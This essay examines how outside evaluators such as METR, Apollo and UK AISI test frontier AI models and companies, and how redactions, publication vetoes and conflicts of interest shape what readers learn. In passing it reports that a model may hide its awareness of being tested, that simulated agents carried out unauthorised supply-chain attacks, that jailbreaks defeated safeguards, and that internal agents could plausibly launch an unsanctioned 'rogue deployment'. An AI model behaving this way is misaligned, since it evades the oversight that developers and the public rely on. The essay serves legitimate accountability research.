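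A developer's edits can make a published report milder than the evaluator's view, a risk that METR's assurance about its conclusions and tone addresses. A developer's veto makes a missing report hard to interpret, though it doesn't make published reports less accurate. METR's list contains no report on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also has none on GPT-6 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published in September 2026. METR may not have had the staff to test these models or been invited to, or it may have contributed only to a system card. Nothing suggests that OpenAI blocked a report, but the list alone cannot rule it out.

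METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" that the public can rely on, but defends the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the "additional friction" of formal oversight. This is a reasonable argument for an early experiment. A developer that keeps control over publication will probably share more, and METR learned things from OpenAI that it could not have discovered by testing. The argument weakens as evaluators rely more on private information, because a growing share of their conclusions then needs the developer's permission. METR called its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work a "pilot". Seven months later it had dropped that word, but OpenAI still had the same control over publication.

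### What METR removed from the GPT-5 report

METR has been more specific about the GPT-5 review. Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, Sato listed what METR had redacted from the public report:

- further details and specific language from the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the launch

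Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a document that was "public and not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". In later footnotes, METR says more broadly that it makes sense for developers to check a report for accidental leaks, because they should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further.

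The list makes this assurance more credible, because readers can judge whether such material could have changed the conclusions. The most significant loss is the checklist's full wording. OpenAI's card summarises one assurance as "no known evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results". The value of that assurance depends on who at OpenAI looked for such evidence and what they counted as a direct contradiction, which the full wording might have explained. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says the review did not change its conclusions but doesn't list what, if anything, was removed.

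### Why METR keeps a test secret before release

An evaluator cannot publish an access statement while a model is unannounced, because even disclosing that a test is under way may reveal the developer's plans. In a February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures, METR describes six levels. The most restricted end covers information about unreleased models, including their capabilities, the timing of evaluations and the identity of the developer. Only the researchers directly involved may have this information.

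Those researchers give each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows the company's name. For each evaluation, they work on a secret copy of METR's code. METR also warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

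Staff must not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a journalist asks whether METR is testing new models from three companies. If METR says no about two and declines to comment on the third, the journalist can guess that METR is testing the third company's model. To prevent this, METR has to decline to comment every time.

The policy also limits what METR's researchers may say about the industry. They may compare the measured performance of two models, but outside official communications they should avoid blanket claims, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability. Someone with private access could easily give away a secret by making such a claim, or by suddenly refusing to make it.

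An evaluator can publish the dates of a test soon after a launch without breaching its duties. METR published its day-by-day timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after the timeline's last entry. If a test never leads to a report, however, the public would not know that it began, and METR's rules would discourage staff from mentioning it later.

### Apollo Research and UK AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo Research and UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI summarises their findings in the system card. Apollo found that the model showed explicit awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo warned that the drop could mean that the new model was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was harder to see.

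The access terms might help readers decide between these explanations, but OpenAI left them out of its summary. It didn't specify whether Apollo could read the full chain of thought of both models, or how long Apollo had. OpenAI disclosed more in the GPT-5 card, where it said that Apollo had "rate-limited access" to the model's internal reasoning.

The passage on UK AISI's alignment tests addresses this problem. The institute had the full chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so the card advises caution about comparisons that rely on the models' reasoning. Without that warning, a reader could mistake a change in the evaluator's access for a change in the model.

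OpenAI also describes the access UK AISI had when it attacked the model's safeguards. The institute could read the exact policy wording and the chain of thought of the model that monitors conversations, and it could see immediately how OpenAI's filters had classified each attempt. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Real attackers would lack this access and might need much longer, so the access terms matter even though the test found a problem. OpenAI doesn't give the total length of the work or the publication terms.

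UK AISI publishes some findings itself, including unfavourable ones. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra, a released model, carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. This doesn't show whether OpenAI has any right to review or delay the institute's reports.

In a September 2026 post, Apollo Research objected to the usual timing of outside tests, arguing that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. METR had raised a related problem with GPT-5, according to OpenAI's card for that model. It noted that by the time it received access, the best time to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed, because a model can cause harm inside the company or through theft before release. METR also received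 GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of the GPT-6 generation, as a finished model. It wrote that without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, it could not check whether such models were learning to evade the company's monitoring.

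## The AEF-1 standard and other templates for reporting access

METR decided what to include in its statements about OpenAI's models, and it did not always include the same facts. It published day-by-day dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but no duration for GPT-5.6 Sol. A template with fixed questions makes such gaps easier to spot, because readers notice a blank answer more readily than a missing sentence. Evaluators have written one for their own use, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

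The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI models behave, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency. Evaluators therefore helped write the questions they now answer about themselves. AEF-1 came out after both the EU Code and SB 53, so neither requires anyone to use it.

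### What AEF-1 forbids and what it requires evaluators to disclose

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes its main rules on independence in a critical review, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

Some arrangements cannot meet the standard even if they are fully disclosed. Section 2.2 requires that an evaluator be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A testing firm that OpenAI owned and ran could not truthfully state this for a test of an OpenAI model.

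Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". These include any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and any evaluation staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator with such a conflict can still satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it to readers.

A statement that an evaluation met AEF-1's conditions therefore does not show whether the evaluator had no conflicts of interest or had several and disclosed them all. Readers need the completed checklist to find out.

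Both conditions are written in the past tense, as statements about completed work. This suits a published report, but a checklist cannot help when a developer leaves an assessment and the evaluator publishes nothing, because there is no report for it to accompany.

### Which answers help a reader

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to evaluation projects, using public documents on twelve of them, including African projects and international joint testing exercises. Its researchers had no help from the evaluators and could not see the contracts, so they inferred access and independence from the documents. They warn that "not documented" in their results means that something was unreported, not that it was absent. The documents also did not show whether Canada and Kenya had left some of the testing to others by agreement or because something prevented them from doing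 it.

The researchers add that AEF-1 fits some of their cases imperfectly because the Forum designed it for third-party tests of a developer's system. A joint exercise between governments has no single relationship between an outside evaluator and a developer to explain. Contracts pose a more general problem because publication terms are usually in a private agreement, and only the evaluator or the developer can answer questions about them.

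For its mental health evaluation, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations, as Axios reported in *Study* (2026). Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar requests when the user's distress should have been apparent.

Reporting the number of conversations is more informative than just answering "yes" to a question about whether the team had enough resources, because the number helps readers estimate how rare a behaviour the team was likely to catch.

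Simply answering "yes" when asked whether access was adequate would be just as unhelpful. An ordinary customer's access may suit a test of how chatbots treat distressed users best, because the filters and system prompt are part of what users encounter. Readers would still want to know whether the testers used the consumer app or a programming interface, which may lack some of the app's safeguards, and on which dates, since companies update their products. The same access would seriously limit a test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

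A yes-or-no answer works better for a narrow fact, such as whether the developer had the right to block publication. Even then, if the answer is yes, readers also need to know whether the developer used that right and, if so, whether the conclusions depended on what it removed.

The employment question in AEF-1 also calls for a yes or no, but it covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Luke Hewitt, a co-author of Transluce's report evaluating GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. If the consulting had ended, a truthful answer would be "no", and a reader who relied on it would not learn of the connection.

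### The conflicts that Bak-Coleman says the checklist misses

Hewitt's case is one of several that Bak-Coleman collected in two essays. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), was about the people and money behind the Forum's twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman argued that many of them grew with donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on AI risk, and that they share staff with one another and with industry. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

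Dattani's links are between two evaluators, which may make them think alike but does not give a developer power over them. Hedley's former job is more relevant to a reader of a report on OpenAI. People involved with the Forum responded to the first essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and the second essay, published on 3 December, critiques it.

Its simplest complaint is that the employment question has no time window. The scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper, and Bak-Coleman says that every conflict-of-interest policy he has read includes a time window. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its Frontier Risk Report. METR assessed OpenAI and other companies in that report, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his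 recent job at OpenAI.

The question also does not cover jobs that have not started. One evaluator on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could still record "No" for simultaneous employment. The question did not require METR to disclose this serious conflict, but METR did so in the report's list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source for the talks.

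The wording of Section 2.4 weakens the criticism a little, because it covers all "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which can easily include job negotiations and recent employment. The fault is in the narrower question beneath it. People tend to answer the specific question on a form, so a less careful evaluator could simply write "No". The Forum could fix this by adding a few words on past jobs and current negotiations.

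Section 2.2 bars only the developer whose system is under test from controlling the evaluator, so control by a rival would not break the rule. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether the investment gives Anthropic any control. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Readers could then allow for the risk that Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, rather than too mild, as an evaluator under OpenAI's control might be.

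Whether a rival's investment should disqualify an evaluator is a question of eligibility rather than disclosure. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology restrict members of their guideline-writing panels who have such ties without disqualifying them. A member with ties to a competing product's maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned.

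Bak-Coleman opens the second essay with an invented case that combines several conflicts of interest. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He also fears that the company won't invite him to evaluate it again if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the checklist would reveal any of this.

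The fear of losing future access is the hardest of these problems to solve with a form. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, has described the need to stay on good terms with the companies. Any evaluator who depends on a developer's permission has this incentive, so almost all of them would answer a question about it the same way. An evaluator could disclose related facts, such as whether it already has a signed agreement for the next test or how much free model usage it receives. Those facts would help readers compare evaluators, but the incentive would remain as long as developers decide who gets access.

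The table sorts the alleged gaps by whether a better question would close them.

| Possible conflict | AEF-1's treatment, according to Bak-Coleman | Would another question help? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting work | The employment question covers only current work | Yes: ask about the past four years |
| Job talks during the evaluation | The same question misses them | Yes: ask about offers and negotiations |
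| Relative's shares | No specific prompt catches the sister's shares in the invented case | Yes: ask about close relatives beyond the household |
| Donor's stake in an AI company | Donors can have undisclosed stakes | Yes: ask about the main funders' holdings |
| Rival's stake in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose it, but AEF-1 does not expressly bar control by a rival | Only about the rival's powers; a ban would need a new rule |
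| Hope of future access | AEF-1 cannot address it | Only partly |

Most of these are gaps in disclosure that are easy to close. The donor question might take the most work, since an evaluator may not know what a foundation's founder owns. The evaluator could at least name its largest funders and say whether it asked them about this.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 ignores existing research on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to the contributors' own work. The policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is shorter, at about a page. The criticism about neglected research is fair, because disclosure policies in medicine usually set a time window and AEF-1's question about employment doesn't. The comparison of length is less fair, because a medical journal's policy doesn't have to cover access to an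 unreleased model or a developer's right to review the text.

### Templates from researchers and governments

*Audit Cards* (2025), which came out eight months before AEF-1, takes a broader view of what readers need. Based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, it proposes a template with six kinds of context: who the auditor is, the scope of the evaluation, its methodology, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and review mechanisms. Access terms belong under resources, but publication terms fit better under process integrity or review, so an evaluator who completed only the resources part could leave out a developer's veto over publication.

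The template also applies three principles throughout: justification, limitations and assumptions. Suppose Example Labs had five business days with a checkpoint. Under these principles, it might explain that the launch date fixed the length of the test, report that it had no time to rerun failed tasks, and state its assumption that the developer would not change the model's safeguards before release. A reader could then check that assumption against the system card.

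The paper proposing audit cards suggests adding their information to existing model and system cards, where SB 53 also lets developers put their account of third-party evaluators. A developer could then adopt the template without changing how it publishes, but the developer would be writing the account instead of the evaluator.

METR staff also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. As of November 2025, it focused on chemical and biological weapons. STREAM mainly helps readers judge the quality of a company's tests. AEF-1 also covers the company's relationship with an outside tester, so a system card that follows only STREAM could leave readers uninformed about that relationship.

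Evaluation Cards, a format introduced in June 2026, addresses the problem that leaderboards, benchmark papers, model cards and company blogs present results in incompatible ways and omit details that readers need to interpret them. The format comes with a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and it can display the same information differently for researchers and other readers. It is useful for studying access terms mainly because it makes omissions countable. If every card had a field for the length of an outside test, anyone could work out how often developers left it blank.

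Governments have focused on other parts of the problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation, which aspects of the system and which risks or opportunities it examines, and the contexts to which the results apply. This information is less specific than answers about days of access or checkpoints, but readers need it to interpret those answers. Four days of ordinary customer access might be enough to check how a chatbot responds to a familiar set of requests, but far too little to conclude that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack.

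The Canadian advice accompanies a wider effort by national institutes. Ten members make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI expects agreement among the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare.

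Members have found it harder to agree on what evaluators should disclose. UK AISI's summary of one of the network's discussions lists open questions about what information evaluators should share and how flexible their report templates should be. Disclosing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability, and a single template may not suit both a public benchmark and a test of weapons knowledge.

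Neither difficulty applies much to access terms. Disclosing them reveals no dangerous methods, and the same few questions about version, time, information and publication rights make sense for almost any test of a developer's model. The institutes could therefore standardise a short passage on access and let evaluators choose the format of the rest.

### A single label for the depth of an audit

The AI Assurance Levels are meant to summarize the depth of an outside audit in one label, whereas all these templates produce text that someone has to read. The levels come from AVERI, a research institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the founding framework, "Frontier AI Auditing", which AVERI published with 47 co-authors.

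A frontier AI audit in this sense is broader than a test of a model. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. There are four levels. AAL-1 stands for an audit of a system within a limited period, and AAL-4 for continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. (These levels are separate from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe an evaluator's access to a model and information about it.)

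The argument for a label is that it could inform the public when the evidence behind an audit cannot be published. Many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. A company could still publish the level of the audit, and a customer or journalist could see which developers had allowed a deeper examination. A label would also make it harder for a developer to describe a brief check in the same words as a year of close scrutiny.

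The disadvantage is that very different arrangements must share a label. Suppose an audit has five access terms (model access, information, time, staff and computing support, and publication terms), each of which can be poor, fair or good. That gives 243 (3⁵) possible combinations. With only four labels, at least one label must cover 61 or more of them.

How much this matters depends on the rule for awarding a level. If every term has to reach a minimum, none can be very bad, though the label won't show which are better than required. If strengths can offset weaknesses, a long audit with excellent staff might earn a high level even though the developer withheld important documents, and readers who saw only the label couldn't tell.

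Publication terms don't fit well on a scale that ranks audits by depth of access. Deeper access exposes an auditor to more confidential material, which gives developers more reason to demand control over the text. An auditor with continuous access to a company's systems could therefore do the most thorough work and be the least free to describe it. For example, Anthropic gave METR high access for its assessment of the company, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

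From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, which AVERI had endorsed, on 6 July 2026. Because the developers will commission the audits, an auditor may still hope for repeat business from the company it examines. A published summary could easily include an assurance level, but it should give the access terms alongside it, including who could edit the summary.

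## Two METR assessments inside AI companies and their redaction statements

In 2026 METR published two assessments of AI companies, using internal data that no outsider could gather by prompting a model. The first, in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the second, in November, covered only Anthropic. Companies have more to protect in this kind of work than in a test of one model, so METR put a redaction statement at the top of each report to tell readers whether anything important was missing. The May statement is one sentence. The November statement is much longer and refers readers to a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss.

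### One public report on four companies

In November 2025 METR announced a plan for regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The first to appear was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concerns the companies' internal use of AI between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they had a launch coming. The work had four phases:

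1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

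METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not yet make one that would withstand a serious effort to shut it down, but expected a deployment that could to become much more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft to notify them, and their comments led only to minor corrections and additions. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, but when it published its post on GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks later, OpenAI again had the right to approve the text.

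Each company had much more control over information about itself. It could redact or anonymise anything not already public. It could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. That approval came after the private reports, so a company could read METR's conclusions about it before deciding whether to stay.

METR said in posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* that participants had "no editorial control". That is accurate about the wording, but a company that decides which facts an author may use still has some influence over what they can write.

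### What METR left out of the May report

In the May report's redaction statement, METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Elsewhere in the summary, it says it flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls "a subjective judgment call". METR did not flag the companies' removal of "a number of interesting pieces of color supporting our key claims".

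The missing details supported METR's claims, so the published case is probably somewhat weaker than the one METR could have made. When a passage gives little evidence, readers cannot tell whether METR had little or had to leave some out.

METR also held back for the sake of its relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment. Any careful author would drop such a claim, but METR may have been stricter with criticism than with praise, which would tilt the report in the companies' favour. A redaction statement doesn't guard against this because it covers only what the company removed, not what the evaluator chose to leave out.

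The lack of comparisons also deprives the companies' customers of information they would want. In a progress report for its supporters, METR describes the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents as "of variable quality" without naming the best or the worst.

Some of the evidence would be hard for readers to check even without redactions. METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and readers have only the companies' word for this. These statements matter because much of the case for monitoring depends on the reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing.

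METR's post gives an unusually frank account of its compromises. A commenter on the post summed up the arrangement: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR was less frank in the progress report, where it called the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind and said that the depth of access had let it bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". METR didn't mention the silent exits or the unflagged redactions there, so anyone who read only that report would have more confidence in the result than METR's fuller account supports.

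### How silent exits can distort the record

A silent exit does the most harm when readers judge an industry by its published assessments. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments, 30 of them unfavourable to the company, and half of the companies with unfavourable results withdraw before publication. Evaluators then publish 85 reports, of which 15 are unfavourable. A reader who counts them would conclude that about 18% of assessments are unfavourable, when the true figure is 30%.

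These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the process knows how often companies leave. If *u* is the share of assessments that are unfavourable and *q* is the share of companies with unfavourable results that leave, the unfavourable share of published reports is *u*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *uq*). If 30 of 100 assessments were unfavourable and nine in ten of those companies left, readers would see 3 unfavourable reports out of 73, or about 4%. Readers would then underestimate how often assessments are unfavourable, even if every published report were accurate.

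The distortion arises because readers take 85 as the total. If evaluators publicly listed each engagement when it began, readers would see that 100 had started and 15 had produced no report. They could then calculate that the unfavourable share was between 15% (if all the missing assessments were favourable) and 30% (if none were). Readers still would not know what the missing assessments found, and some might have ended for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff. Evaluators have to list engagements at the start because a list compiled afterwards might have to omit every company that had used its right to leave silently.

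METR keeps quiet about tests of unreleased models to avoid revealing a coming launch, but that reason hardly applies to a periodic assessment of a company. Announcing that METR would examine Google's internal use of AI in the spring would reveal nothing to competitors about a particular model.

A better objection is that companies might refuse to take part if they could not leave quietly. METR says it offered that option partly to maintain good working relationships. Some companies that expected a bad result might never start, and a list of engagements would not include them. But people can notice a refusal more easily than a silent exit, because they can see which large developers are missing from the list.

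The public record of METR's own engagements is incomplete. METR's *Updates* page gives dates for its publications, so an assessment appears there only if METR publishes something about it. METR's home page names Amazon, alongside the four companies in the May report, as a past partner in pilot risk assessments. The home page gives no dates, and METR may have worked with Amazon separately, so this is not evidence that Amazon left the 2026 pilot. A list of engagements would save readers from guessing and protect companies from unfounded suspicion.

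Anthropic came closer to this approach in the autumn. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already been studying Anthropic for about nine weeks, and the announcement did not list individual assessments. But it came three weeks before METR's next major report on the company, so people would probably have noticed if no report had appeared.

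### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that report on 5 November 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, a speedup that could lead to AI systems that improve their successors with less and less human involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff spent roughly 28 person-weeks on it, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. As usual, METR was not paid for the work, and it used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data.

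METR's staff reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. The material also included forecasts of a future model's performance, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore depended partly on what Anthropic's staff chose to show it.

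METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

### The right to disclose redactions

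Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. In return, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says these terms come from its approach to risk assessment, which it published on 14 October 2026.

Both parts of this right help readers. If METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions, readers would not know whether Anthropic had cut a project's name or the main argument. METR might struggle to explain why material was missing if it could describe only how its findings depended on that material. A contractual right also prevents the developer from later treating the redactions themselves as a secret.

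METR used both parts. It wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but it says the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

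Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement, the company had given broader reasons for not publishing everything: malicious people could use some of the information, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

The November redactions have both a commercial and a safety reason. Anthropic would lose an advantage if rivals learned how it was improving its models so quickly, and anyone who considers rapid acceleration dangerous should hesitate to publish instructions for achieving it. These are good reasons to withhold training methods, but weaker reasons to withhold rough totals or a staff member's general impression, which would help a competitor much less. Readers cannot judge whether Anthropic redacted the right material without seeing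 it.

### Redaction statements under different terms

The number of redactions is a poor guide to an evaluator's freedom, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show. In that report, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change any conclusions.

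| METR's publication | The company's power | What METR reported | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Redact its non-public information or leave silently; no right to approve the public report | No important redactions except those noted; some supporting details removed | How much the companies removed, and whether any company left |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions | Whether Anthropic has vetoed other reviews |
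| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | What that evidence contained, and how strongly it supports the conclusions |

The October review reports no redactions, but it also gave the company the most power. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so readers would see a "no redactions" statement only if the company allowed publication. The October reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had much less confidential material to quote than the team that spent eleven weeks with the company's data. Ranking the publications from least material removed to most would put the most deeply informed one last.

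The longer statement in November is more useful than the sentence in May because the table shows readers which important parts of the argument rested on evidence they were not allowed to read. The May sentence gave them only METR's general judgment that nothing important was missing except where noted. In both cases METR decided what counted as important, and readers cannot check that decision from either statement.

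The evaluators' interests therefore affect how far readers can trust a redaction statement. METR completed an AEF-1 checklist for each assessment, but the employment question did not require METR to mention a contributor's recent job at OpenAI in May or an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic in November. An evaluator who hopes to join a company might be slower to contest its redactions or to call a missing passage important. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a team working under such terms could exclude anyone with a job offer from redaction decisions.

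### How much of the November argument readers can follow

Readers can trace the basis for the estimate that the rate of progress has doubled in more detail than the basis for the other findings. The estimate draws heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers can therefore see that the benchmarks are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling of the rate.

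Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the estimate because it includes scores for unreleased models, and the public evidence is weaker than the evidence METR used. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

Readers have less evidence about what caused the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Checking this would require Anthropic's compute figures, which are among the details the company calls commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The finding that there is no clear bottleneck is among the most worrying in the report, and readers have to trust METR for much of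 it.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. This may be right, but METR's own account is more cautious. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers who know only that the missing evidence was important cannot tell whether it would make them more or less worried. They would need to know whether each withheld item had raised or lowered METR's estimate, which METR could often reveal without describing the item.

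Public attention was also split between the redactions and a striking number. Bot Mutiny put the redactions in its headline. AP (2026), in a one-line summary of its story, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the uncertainty or the missing evidence. A redaction statement at the top of a report does little for people who see only someone else's summary. METR could reach more of them by putting the limitation in the same sentence as the headline figure.

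### When an evaluator can read the private version

METR published a second, shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as its main assessment. Anthropic had published a redacted version of the Risk Report but let METR read a private one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The redaction terms were the same as for the main assessment, and METR stated that the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

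*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

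Both of Anthropic's statements could be true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the public wording did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was about it. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. An evaluator who had only the public report could not have noticed the difference between the two statements.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it apparently allowed METR to publish these details even though they made Anthropic's public wording look poor. This is better evidence of good faith than a company's statement that it redacted nothing from a favourable review. The review also shows that outside access can be useful without new experiments, because METR could compare what a company tells the public with what it writes internally and publish the difference.

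### Evidence or judgment

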